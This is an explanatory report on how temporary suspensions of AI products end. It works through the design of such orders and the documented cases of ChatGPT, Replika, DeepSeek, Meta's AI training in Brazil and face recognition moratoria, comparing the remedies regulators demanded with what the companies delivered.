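# How temporary AI suspensions end: demanded remedies and conditions for lifting

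## What a temporary suspension is, and the ways it can end

A temporary AI suspension is an order or decision that stops an AI product, use or activity for a time and leaves its return possible. Since 2019 governments have suspended chatbots, driverless taxis and face recognition, and a few companies have halted their own products. The results have varied. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the chatbot ChatGPT went offline there. It returned four weeks later, and OpenAI said it had met the authority's conditions, according to Fortune (2023). In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition software, hoping the US Congress would write rules in the meantime. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt "until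 further notice", as Dastin (2021) reported for Reuters.

Both suspensions were temporary at first. OpenAI had a list of changes it could make in a few weeks. Amazon had not named any change to its own software that would end its suspension, and had said only that it hoped a legislature would act.

### Five design choices

Anyone who imposes a suspension decides, explicitly or by omission, what stops, for how long, what must change, who judges whether it has changed, and what happens if nobody acts.

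A suspension usually stops a particular activity, such as data processing or use by certain customers, rather than the AI system itself. The Garante acts under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or forbid the processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so limiting that processing blocks the service. How many people a suspension affects can also depend on a practical detail. When the Garante acted against Replika, a companion chatbot from the US company Luka, it was mainly worried about children. But Replika had no age check that could separate children from adults, so Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) extended the halt to every user in Italy. Amazon's suspension was narrower. The police lost access to Rekognition, while organisations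 that use it to find victims of human trafficking kept theirs.

A suspension may last for a fixed term, for the duration of an investigation, until a particular event, or for an unstated period. Amazon chose a fixed term, which the ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, expected to end on 10 June 2021. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had no plans to sell face recognition to the police until there was a national law, in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected.

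A *remedy* is a specific change that the regulator demands, such as an age check or the deletion of data. An *exit condition* is a broader term for whatever must be true, or whoever must decide, for the suspension to end. Some remedies are *preconditions*, which the company must meet before it may resume, and others are *later duties*, which fall due afterwards. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set the terms for ChatGPT's return, contains seven preconditions and two later duties. A moratorium that lasts until a law is passed has an exit condition but may contain no remedy, in which case the suspended party can do nothing to speed its end except lobby.

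Someone then has to decide, based on some evidence, whether the change has happened. In the ChatGPT case, the evidence was largely OpenAI's own account. The Garante asked OpenAI to report what it had done. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), on the day ChatGPT returned, the Garante explained its decision by citing a note in which OpenAI described its measures. The Garante kept the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if the measures proved inadequate. Bringing back a lifted suspension because the company broke the conditions is called *reimposition*. A regulator can also inspect the changes before lifting a suspension, or the parties can let outsiders decide whether the conditions have been met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would loosen an international limit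 on AI development.

The fifth choice is the *default rule*, which determines whether the suspension continues or lapses if nobody acts by the deadline, and therefore which side has to act. Italian procedure has one rule of each kind. In an urgent case the Garante's president can issue an order alone, but it becomes void from the day it was adopted unless the full panel ratifies it at a meeting held within thirty days. The panel ratified the ChatGPT order on 8 April 2023. From then on, ChatGPT would stay offline if nobody acted, so delay hurt OpenAI but not the authority's case. Amazon's one-year suspension would have expired if the company had done nothing, but Amazon extended it about three weeks before the end date.

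### Four kinds of suspension

The kinds of suspension differ mainly in who has the legal power to begin and end them.

An *interim order* is an urgent order that a regulator makes before it has finished investigating. It can come quickly because it rests on preliminary findings. The Garante, for example, acted against ChatGPT ten days after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The order binds the company until the investigation ends, when it lapses or a final decision replaces it. In Italy, disobeying it carries a criminal penalty as well as fines.

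A *suspended permit* is possible only where a company needs a permit to operate, as driverless taxi companies do in California. The authority withdraws the permit temporarily, and the company has to satisfy the authority to get it back. Most countries require no permit to offer a chatbot, which is one reason regulators who wanted to stop one have used privacy law.

In a *moratorium by law*, a legislature halts a whole class of activity, whoever carries it out. The moratorium ends only when the legislature changes the law or the end date written into it arrives, so no single company can end it by improving its product.

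In a *voluntary halt* a company suspends its own product or one use of it. The halt can also be called a moratorium if it covers a whole class of use, as Amazon's did, but it has no legal force. The company can narrow, prolong or drop it without giving reasons, and Amazon gave Reuters none for its extension. The company may also be giving up less than its announcement suggests. When Smith said in 2020 that Microsoft would wait for a national law, he added that the company had not been selling its face recognition to the police.

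### The ways of ending

*Lifting after remedies* is the ending most people associate with the word "temporary". The regulator demands specific changes, the company makes them, and the halt ends because of those changes. ChatGPT in Italy comes close, although OpenAI had yet to carry out its two later duties when the service returned.

In *lifting on an undertaking*, the company promises the changes in writing, and the regulator accepts the promise in place of proof. Undertakings are common in other fields of law. In December 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority closed a consumer case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek by accepting commitments, chiefly clearer warnings that the chatbot can invent facts, and gave the company 90 days to carry them out (AGCM, 2025). When a promise ends a suspension, though, the company returns to the market before it has made the changes, and the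 regulator's main hold on it is then the threat of reimposing the suspension. Many cases fall between these two endings, with some remedies in place and others only promised.

*Extension* means that the term runs out or the awaited event doesn't happen, and whoever is in charge prolongs the halt. An extension with no end date can resemble *conversion into a permanent rule*, which differs in requiring a decision either to keep the activity forbidden or to allow it under lasting terms. With some orders, the distinction is unclear from the start. In January 2025, for example, the Garante imposed a limitation on DeepSeek that it called "definitive" while its investigation was still under way.

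In a *reversal*, the halt ends even though nobody has obtained the remedy. A reversal is *declared* when the responsible body announces it, for example by voting to repeal a ban. It is *silent* when the activity resumes without an announcement from anyone with the authority to permit it.

The last way a suspension can end is *the company's departure*, when the company withdraws the product or closes the business and nobody is left to carry out the demanded remedies. A company's claim to have left needs checking. DeepSeek told the Garante on 29 January 2025 that it had never entered the Italian market and had removed its app from the Italian stores. The next day, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority found that the app was gone but people in Italy could still access the website.

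None of these endings necessarily closes the underlying case. The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT's return and issued its decision eighteen months later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It suspended its block on Replika in June 2023 on six conditions, two of which required only plans, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Nearly two years later, it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million and found the age checks still deficient, according to a press release, Garante Privacy's *AI*. The lifting of Replika's block was therefore not proof that Luka had fixed the problem.

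A suspension can also end in steps. This matters most for a *frontier pause*, which halts or caps the development of the most capable AI systems. Several proposals would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Finke calls a condition for raising such a cap a *relaxation condition*, and a condition for ending the agreement permanently a *termination condition*. A termination condition is a special case of a relaxation condition, because a high enough cap limits nobody.

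### Two hard cases

DeepSeek's withdrawal from South Korean app stores is hard to classify because it was formally voluntary but happened during an investigation. In February 2025 the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it made improvements, and DeepSeek accepted, according to Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). The app left the stores on 15 February, though people who had already installed it could keep using it. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls this a "self-imposed suspension".

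DeepSeek's suspension is best described as a voluntary halt with conditions for ending it set by the regulator. The company was expected to decide for itself when to end the halt, once it had raised its standards to meet Korean law, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. But the regulator had proposed the halt, was inspecting the company throughout, and wrote the list of improvements. The list could also gain legal force, because if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, its acceptance would count as an official correction order, with a duty to report back, as Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explained.

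This suspension was lifted on an undertaking. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after ten weeks. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, the commission had not yet verified one of its central demands, the deletion of user prompts that DeepSeek had sent to a Chinese company. The commission's case stayed open for another seven months, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its end to 27 November 2025.

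The other hard case is a ban that the police ignore. Suppose a city council forbids its police to use face recognition and never repeals the ordinance, yet officers go on obtaining matches. All five design choices still stand on paper, and anyone checking a list of laws in force would count the ban as a success. A single officer's breach doesn't end the ban, but it seems right to speak of a silent reversal once the practice is regular and the people responsible for enforcing the ban know of it and let it continue. Whether officers are breaking the ban also depends on its wording. If the ordinance only forbids them to operate the software, it may have a gap that lets them ask a neighbouring force to run a photograph for them. They would be breaking it if it also forbade them to use the results.

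Orders against companies can also remain in force while the activity continues. The Garante's "definitive" limitation ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after it took effect, officials at AGCM, another Italian authority, typed a greeting into DeepSeek's web chat and received a friendly answer in Italian. Six days later, AGCM accepted commitments from DeepSeek that included a full Italian translation of the terms of use for visitors from Italian internet addresses. Cases like these need separate entries for the order's legal status and for whether the activity has actually stopped.

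### The cases

The table lists the main documented cases, which are not a random sample. Regulators that publish their orders, as the Garante does, are easy to study, and so are companies that reporters follow closely, while a small firm that quietly drops a product after a letter from an official may leave no public trace. The cases can therefore show that a certain ending happens and how it comes about, but not how common it is.

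| Case | Dates | Body acting | Kind | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | Garante | Interim order | Lifted after OpenAI reported meeting seven preconditions; two later duties remained |
| Replika, Italy | 2 February to 22 June 2023 | Garante | Interim order | Lifted on six conditions, two of them plans; fine in 2025 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek, on the privacy commission's recommendation | Voluntary halt under investigation | Lifted on an undertaking |
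| DeepSeek, Italy | From 30 January 2025 | Garante | Urgent order with a "definitive" limitation | Company denied being in the market and removed its app; web chat still answering in December 2025 |
| Amazon Rekognition, police use | From June 2020 | Amazon | Voluntary halt | Extended in May 2021 with no end date |
| Microsoft face recognition, police sales | From June 2020 | Microsoft | Voluntary halt | No end date; waiting for a federal law |
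| Face recognition cameras in public places, Italy | From December 2021 | Parliament | Moratorium by law | Extended in 2023, from the end of that year to the end of 2025 |
| Police face recognition, New Orleans | December 2020 to July 2022 | City council | Ban by ordinance | Declared reversal in part: the council allowed searches for violent crimes |
| Cruise driverless taxis, California | From October 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended permit | Departure: the owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 |

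## ChatGPT in Italy and its published list of demands

While ChatGPT was offline in Italy, the Garante published a list of its demands on OpenAI, with a deadline for each. In late 2024 it also published OpenAI's responses. Few suspensions are documented this fully, so this case is useful for checking which demands OpenAI met, and whether it mattered that some were due before the service returned and others afterwards.

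### From the leak to the list

On 20 March 2023, a bug in open-source software showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations for about nine hours. It may also have exposed paid subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the decision that closed the authority's investigation, put the number of people potentially affected in Italy at 440. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Three days later it notified the Irish data protection authority, assuming that the Irish authority would inform its counterparts in other countries. OpenAI never notified the Garante, which acted on press reports.

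In interim order no. 112 of 30 March, Garante Privacy (2023) gave four grounds for the suspension, none of which was the leak that had set off the case. OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, how it used that data. It had no adequate legal basis for training its models on the data. ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

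The interim order contained no list of remedies. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the allegations. It announced that the halt would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), by the Italian news agency AGI. That condition is of little use to a company that disagrees with the regulator about what the law requires, as OpenAI did. It later argued, for example, that neither Italian law nor the GDPR obliged it to verify users' ages. In the meantime, it blocked access from Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

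The Garante's list of demands came out of talks with OpenAI. On 3 April OpenAI asked for a meeting, and two days later its top managers spoke to the Garante's panel by video. In letters of 6 and 7 April the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to lift its order. On 11 April the panel adopted a second order, no. 114, which contained nine demands. At a hearing a year later, OpenAI said it had sent a letter of commitments before the second order. If that is accurate, some of the demands were things OpenAI had already offered to do, which makes it less surprising that it met most of them quickly.

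### The nine demands and OpenAI's answers

Order no. 114 was unusual because it let the suspension end without another vote or inspection by the Garante's panel. It suspended the interim order from the moment OpenAI met the first seven demands, and OpenAI only had to report by 30 April what it had done. All nine demands were also binding in their own right, so even after the service was back, OpenAI could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for ignoring any of them.

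The demands in the table come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, and OpenAI's answers come from the decision of November 2024. The last column compares the two and, except for the campaign, relies on OpenAI's own description of what it did.

| Demand | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI reported | Met as worded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI trains on personal data, and what their rights are | 30 April | A privacy policy covering training | Yes |
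| 2. Give people in Italy, users or not, an online tool to object to the use of data that OpenAI obtained from third parties | 30 April | An online form for objection and deletion, and an email address | Yes |
| 3. Give them a tool to have false personal data corrected or, where that is technically impossible, deleted | 30 April | Research on correction was continuing; people could send requests by email or through the same form | In part |
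| 4. Link to the notice where people can read it before registering, and show it to existing users when they return | 30 April | Links on the home, login and registration pages; a pop-up window for existing users | Yes |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legitimate interest | Yes |
| 6. If relying on legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their data | 30 April | An opt-out form | Yes |
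| 7. Add an age gate that excludes anyone who declares an age under 18 | 30 April | A gate that excluded under-13s and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared parental consent | No |
| 8. Submit a plan for age verification that keeps out under-13s, and older minors without parental consent | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Five options on 31 May; a provider chosen by 29 September | Largely |
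| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | An interview, newspaper notices, a web page and a planned video, without prior agreement | No |

OpenAI's letter about the first seven demands is dated 28 April, the day ChatGPT returned, so the Garante had almost no time to examine the changes unless it had seen them beforehand.

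OpenAI could meet most of the preconditions with little effort, by publishing text, adding links and putting forms on its website. It had started on some of this before the ban. According to OpenAI, users had been able since February 2023 to keep their conversations out of training by filling in an online form, so for the sixth demand it mainly had to make an existing option easier to find.

The demand about the legal basis was also easy to satisfy on paper. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six grounds, which include contract and legitimate interest. Contract covers what is needed to deliver a service that someone has signed up for. Legitimate interest covers a company's own purposes, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them, and gives those people a right to object. OpenAI said that it had relied on contract only for providing the service,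 and that its privacy policy of 14 March already cited legitimate interest for developing it. Declaring a legal basis does not show that it is valid. The Garante left that question open in April 2023 and had still not answered it in November 2024, when it passed the matter to the Irish authority.

Two of the preconditions were harder, and OpenAI did not fully meet either before access returned.

The correction tool was meant to address false statements about people, one of the four grounds for the ban. A chatbot produces likely text from patterns learned in training rather than looking up a record that somebody can edit, so there may be no single entry to correct. The Garante seems to have anticipated this, since it accepted deletion where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI reported in April that it was still researching correction and that people could send in requests. By November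 2023, it said it would correct an error where it could, for instance by training the model further, and otherwise keep information about that person out of ChatGPT's answers. When people asked for deletion, it blocked the information from answers and filtered it out of the data for future models. OpenAI could therefore point to the fallback in the order, though blocking an answer is a weaker remedy than removing the data from the model that produced it.

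OpenAI's age gate departed more clearly from what the authority had demanded. According to the authority's press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), people would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI instead asked new users for a date of birth, turned away those under 13, and let in those aged 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed. Existing users had to declare that they were over 13 and, if they were under 18, that they had a parent's consent. A child could lie to get past either gate, but the Garante's would have kept out teenagers who answered honestly until a parent's consent could be checked, while OpenAI's let them in if they said they had it.

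ChatGPT returned anyway, and the Garante enforced a looser condition than the one it had published. It never charged OpenAI with breaching this demand, and in 2024 it counted the age gate as a mitigating factor when it set the fine. It may have accepted the difference because its own long-term rule, in the eighth demand, would also admit teenagers with parental consent.

### After access returned

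The information campaign was due 17 days after the relaunch. The Garante wanted Italians to learn that OpenAI had probably collected their personal data for training, that there was now a notice about it, and that they could ask for deletion. The campaign mattered most for people who did not use ChatGPT, because they had no reason to visit OpenAI's website and were unlikely to find the new notice or the objection form on their own.

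On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had complied. *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI had bought space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It had also made a web page and proposed a video for the Garante to publish on its own channels. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had run the campaign without informing it or agreeing the content with it. It asked for a new plan within a day, then extended the deadline to 23 May. OpenAI offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. On 22 June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and that it didn't have enough information to assess the planned social media activity. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

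OpenAI later attributed the failure to a misunderstanding. It said it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, no marketing department, and little more than a month to organise a national campaign. It also said the order had already set out the main points to communicate. The Garante did not accept the company's size as an excuse. But it did not use the power to intervene again, which it had reserved in April 2023, and ChatGPT stayed online.

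Age verification went better, although slowly. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante a list of options rather than a plan: checks by an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system, AI tools, credit cards combined with another method, or questions to confirm a parent's consent. It pointed out that European regulators had no common position on age verification. The Garante told OpenAI to choose by September. On 29 September, the day before the system was due to be in use, OpenAI reported that it had chosen Yoti, an age-check company.

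Yoti would check ages through its own app, by scanning an identity document, or by estimating age from a selfie. OpenAI put the selfie estimate's error at 1.79 years, which is large when one of the cut-offs is 13. The Garante asked for more detail in October. In November OpenAI replied that, after a short trial, it had dropped the app-based check and added a credit card check. It also supplied its contract with Yoti and a privacy risk assessment of the system, which it used only for people in Italy. These documents are good evidence that OpenAI bought and deployed age checks, but much weaker evidence that the checks kept children out.

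### The fine

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a new public campaign, this time for six months and with content the Garante would approve in advance.

The Italian regulator found five sets of infringements. OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, identify a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, properly inform people about the use of their data, check ages, and carry out the campaign as ordered. The first four concerned OpenAI's conduct up to the end of March 2023, and only the campaign concerned the terms on which the suspension had ended. So the fine was mostly a punishment for the launch of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's changes to get back online counted in its favour.

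To explain how serious the breach over the campaign was, the Garante wrote that the return of the service had depended on the campaign. But the April 2023 order tied the return only to the first seven demands, and the campaign was a later duty.

The decision, issued nineteen months after the interim order, left open one of the order's four original grounds, false statements about people. The Garante wrote that this problem was far from resolved and that OpenAI's measures were still developing. Because the infringement was continuing and OpenAI by then had an office in Ireland, the Garante sent that part of the case to the Irish authority.

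### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and filing the case automatically suspended the new campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, under which a company that handles data across several EU countries deals mainly with the national authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. A company with no EU establishment can face every national authority separately, and OpenAI was in that position when the Garante suspended ChatGPT. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante sent its charges, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

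The Garante had tried to deal with this by keeping the infringements it considered finished before that date and passing the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for dividing the case. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate. Under that opinion, creating an establishment during proceedings "will allow the controller to benefit from the one-stop-shop" (English text quoted in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm). Pending cases then move to the new lead authority, and only a final decision settles which authority is competent.

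Much of the dispute was about the Board's statement that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The Garante inferred that the opinion did not cover infringements that had ended. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the nature of each infringement before it could decide whether the authority had the power to act at all. She also noted that other European authorities had handed their own OpenAI files to Ireland.

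Because this point decided the case, the judge did not rule on OpenAI's nine other arguments, which included its defence of the campaign. The annulment therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had complied. It also did not affect the two orders of 2023, which OpenAI had not asked the court to annul. The judge mentioned that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's authority leads the case. On that reading, the Garante could still issue an urgent order against a company based in Ireland, but it would usually have to leave the final decision and any fine to the Irish authority.

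*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, argues that the judge removed the Garante's power without showing how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at launch, and other companies could escape pending fines by opening an office at the right moment. The judge had a partial answer, because the Board chose its cut-off partly to prevent cases in which no authority considers itself in charge. But that answer assumes Ireland can take over the old conduct, which Christakis and Monga doubt. They suggest that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

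It is unclear whether the Garante appealed. Immediately after the ruling, the authority had not seen the reasoning and could not say what it would do, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported that the full reasoning became available on 28 May. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment of 18 March 2026, but this is only weak evidence that there was no appeal, since a database can miss a filing.

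### Did the preconditions work better than the later duties?

Whether a demand was due before or after the Garante lifted the suspension only partly explains whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI met five of the seven preconditions as worded, met the demand for a correction tool only in part, and built a different age gate from the one the Garante had asked for. Of the later duties, it largely delivered the age-verification system, which probably took more work than most of the preconditions. The Garante ordered a campaign twice, but neither order had produced one with its approval by the time the court annulled the second order.

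The Garante formally found OpenAI in breach of only one of the nine demands, the information campaign, which was a later duty rather than a precondition. The breach is hard to attribute to timing, because the campaign was also a different sort of demand. OpenAI could meet the preconditions mostly by changing its own website, and it could choose its own supplier for age verification. The campaign required broadcasters, newspapers and the regulator's approval of the content, and it would have told millions of people how to object to OpenAI's use of their data. OpenAI might have resisted or mishandled it whatever the deadline.

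The Garante also accepted the age gate but rejected the campaign, though both differed from its order. Some of the contrast between preconditions and later duties may therefore come from how strictly the Garante judged them. A regulator that is keeping a popular service offline may be more willing to accept a measure that differs slightly from its order, because insisting on the exact wording would prolong the ban.

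There is better evidence that the suspension as a whole caused changes. Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary, which is critical of Europe's enforcement record, credits it with a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age verification system within weeks. The commentary overstates the last item, since in April OpenAI only asked users to declare their age, and real age checks came in the autumn. But OpenAI told the Garante that it had introduced an objection system for non-users only after the authority intervened, and that measures it adopted then had become part of how the company works. OpenAI was contesting a fine and had some reason to flatter its regulator, but it had little to gain from admitting that non-users previously had no way to object.

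One can't tell from this case which feature of the suspension produced these changes, because the published list, the deadline, the loss of the Italian market and OpenAI's early willingness to talk all came together. Other pressures were also growing as authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened their own investigations that spring. To separate the effect of timing, one would want a similar company facing the same demand as a precondition in one country and as a later duty in another. The Garante could have required OpenAI to get the campaign text approved before the relaunch and to broadcast it afterwards. The dispute of 18 May would then have had to be settled while ChatGPT was still offline.

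## Lifting on a plan, partial compliance or a promise

When ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante relied mostly on a letter in which OpenAI described its own changes. Regulators in Italy, Brazil, South Korea and Southeast Asia have since ended other suspensions on similar evidence, and sometimes on less. The evidence companies had to provide before resuming varied a lot. Later tests sometimes showed whether their changes worked.

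### Four grades of assurance

A regulator that lifts a suspension can have one of four grades of assurance that a remedy is in place.

The weakest basis for lifting a suspension is a *promise*, in which the company says it will make a change but not when. Promises are hard to enforce because, without a deadline, there is no particular day on which the company has broken them. A *dated plan* adds deadlines, so the regulator can tell when the company misses one, though it still has no proof that anything has changed. With a *reported change*, the company says it has already made the change, and someone could check that claim. A *tested change* is one that the regulator, or someone acting for it, has tried out. Undertakings are either promises or dated plans.

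One case often contains several grades of compliance, because a company may have installed one remedy and only promised another. Some remedies hardly need a test, such as a new privacy policy, which anyone can read. Age checks and image filters have to be tested by trying to get past them. Such a test covers only the version of the product that existed that day, and a developer can change a chatbot overnight.

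| Case | Length of suspension | What the regulator accepted | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy (2023) | 140 days | Luka's account of its age gate, and two plans due before reopening | Reported change and dated plan |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil (2024) | 59 days | A compliance plan, with minors' data still off limits | Dated plan |
| DeepSeek, South Korea (2025) | 72 days | Acceptance of the recommendations, a new privacy policy and an opt-out | Reported change, with a promise on deletion |
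| Grok, Malaysia (2026) | 12 days | X's confirmation that it had installed safeguards | Reported change |
| Grok, Philippines (2026) | 8 days at most | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok, Indonesia (2026) | About three weeks | A letter from X describing its measures | Promise, with some reported changes |

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that the regulator tested the main remedy before lifting the suspension.

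### Replika in Italy

Replika users can set up their chatbot as a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner. The Garante opened its case after press reports and its own preliminary checks. It was concerned that minors were getting replies unsuited to their age, including sexual ones. After the order of 2 February 2023, Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy.

Luka asked the Garante to lift the order on 31 March and again on 26 April. The company said it had put an age gate on every registration page, updated its privacy policy and introduced a "cooling-off period" to stop children who were turned away from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. After a hearing on 31 May, it also offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. It proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, and argued that the card payment would serve as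 a further age check.

The Garante suspended its order on 22 June, on six conditions. By 28 July, Luka had to have in place the updated privacy policy, the age gate, the cooling-off period and a simple way for users to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit two plans fifteen days before reopening in Italy, one for keeping out under-18s and one for letting users flag inappropriate replies, and carry them out within fifteen days after reopening. Luka had said in March that the age gate and the cooling-off period already existed, so those two conditions legally required what the company said it was already doing.

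On 14 July Luka wrote that it had met all six conditions and that the measures would take effect in Italy when the service came back. It enclosed its new privacy policy, according to Garante Privacy's decision of April 2025, but a privacy policy can't show whether an age gate works.

The Garante already had some reason to be careful with Luka's statements. In a May 2023 letter, Luka told the authority that the mobile app had kept out under-18s even before the block, but the authority had found that users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to register. Luka also claimed in the letter to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge of the case, but it did not name the Dutch company or provide any supporting documents.

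The Garante's technical checks, which it described in the 2025 decision, found three weaknesses in the age controls:

- A child could register with a false date of birth and then enter the real one in the profile, and nothing happened.
- A child whom the gate had turned away could get in by using a private browsing window and a different email address, even one that didn't exist.
- The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they said unmistakably that they were under 18, and ignored other clear signs.

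The second weakness was in how Luka planned to recognise returning children. Its letter of July 2023 said it would use their account details and a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. A child could get around both by using a new email address in a private window. The Garante could have predicted this from the letter and confirmed it in a few minutes once the service was running.

The third weakness is more awkward because Luka's report was roughly accurate on this point. In March 2023 the company had talked about detecting probable minors from signals in their conversations. By July it described a narrower system, which asked users to reconfirm their age when they said they were under 18. The June conditions had left room for Luka to narrow its promise, since they mentioned language analysis only as a possible addition to the plan. In 2025 the Garante found more or less the system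 Luka had described in July and judged it deficient.

Luka did fix some things. By February 2024 its privacy policy gave a legal basis for each use of data and stated that the service was for adults. But the policy was still available only in English and did not say how long Luka kept people's data. Users could flag replies as inappropriate, although the Garante's testers could not see what effect this had.

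The Garante fined Luka €5 million only for the state of the service on 2 February 2023, before the block. It told Luka to fix the weaknesses that remained after the block by improving its privacy policy and age checks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority ruled on investigation into Replika*. The Garante did not bring back the block. Luka had not responded to the formal charges of February 2024, but it appealed against the decision.

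### Meta's AI training in Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, demanded more detail before it lifted a suspension. From 26 June 2024, Meta's new privacy policy allowed it to train its AI on "publicly available" information from its users, including text, images and video. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop this training in Brazil, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply.

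The ANPD had four objections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis by a privacy think tank:

- Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis, although the posts could reveal sensitive matters such as people's religion or politics, and people who had shared them with friends and family years earlier could not have expected this use.
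- It had notified users in the European Union by email and in the app, but Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting its privacy pages.
- Brazilians had to go through eight steps to reach the form for opting out.
- It had no proper safeguards for the data of children and teenagers.

This suspension was harder to check than a block on a chatbot, because outsiders can see whether a chatbot is offline but not whether a company is training a model on people's photos. The ANPD therefore relied on Meta's own report even for compliance with the suspension itself. It asked the company for a corrected privacy policy and a signed declaration that the processing had stopped, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024).

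Meta soon asked the ANPD to lift the order or, failing that, to allow more time to certify that the training had stopped. On 10 July the ANPD gave it more time, accepting that Meta could not technically confirm a full stop within the original five working days. But it refused to lift the order, because Meta had described measures it intended to take without saying when it would take them or showing that any were in effect. The ANPD gave Meta five more working days to present a plan with a timetable. No other regulator in these cases is known to have rejected a promise and insisted on a dated plan.

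The ANPD approved Meta's plan on 30 August and lifted the suspension for adults' data. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before the new processing began, and to give users and non-users an opt-out form that took fewer clicks. It also agreed to replace identifying details with codes before training, and to take security measures to prevent anyone from working out whose data it was.

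The notice period was useful because millions of Brazilians could have seen whether Meta had failed to send the notices before training was due to start. For the technical measures, which had no such check, the ANPD accepted Meta's commitment to provide evidence as it carried out the plan.

The ANPD kept the suspension in place for the data of people under 18. Lifting a suspension only in part is a sensible compromise when a company has answered some objections better than others, but it depends on the company keeping its word. In its decision, the ANPD did not explain how Meta would keep minors' data out of its training, whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before July, or what should happen to that data if it had.

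The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024) concluded that the plan addressed the main concerns behind the July order. That seems right for the notices and the opt-out. But the ANPD left its first objection, about the legal basis, to the inspection that continued after it lifted the order, so Meta could resume training before anyone had decided whether it was lawful.

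In July, during the talks, Meta went further than the order required and switched off generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp. After the order was lifted, Reuters asked whether the tools would return, and Meta did not answer directly, according to NDTV.

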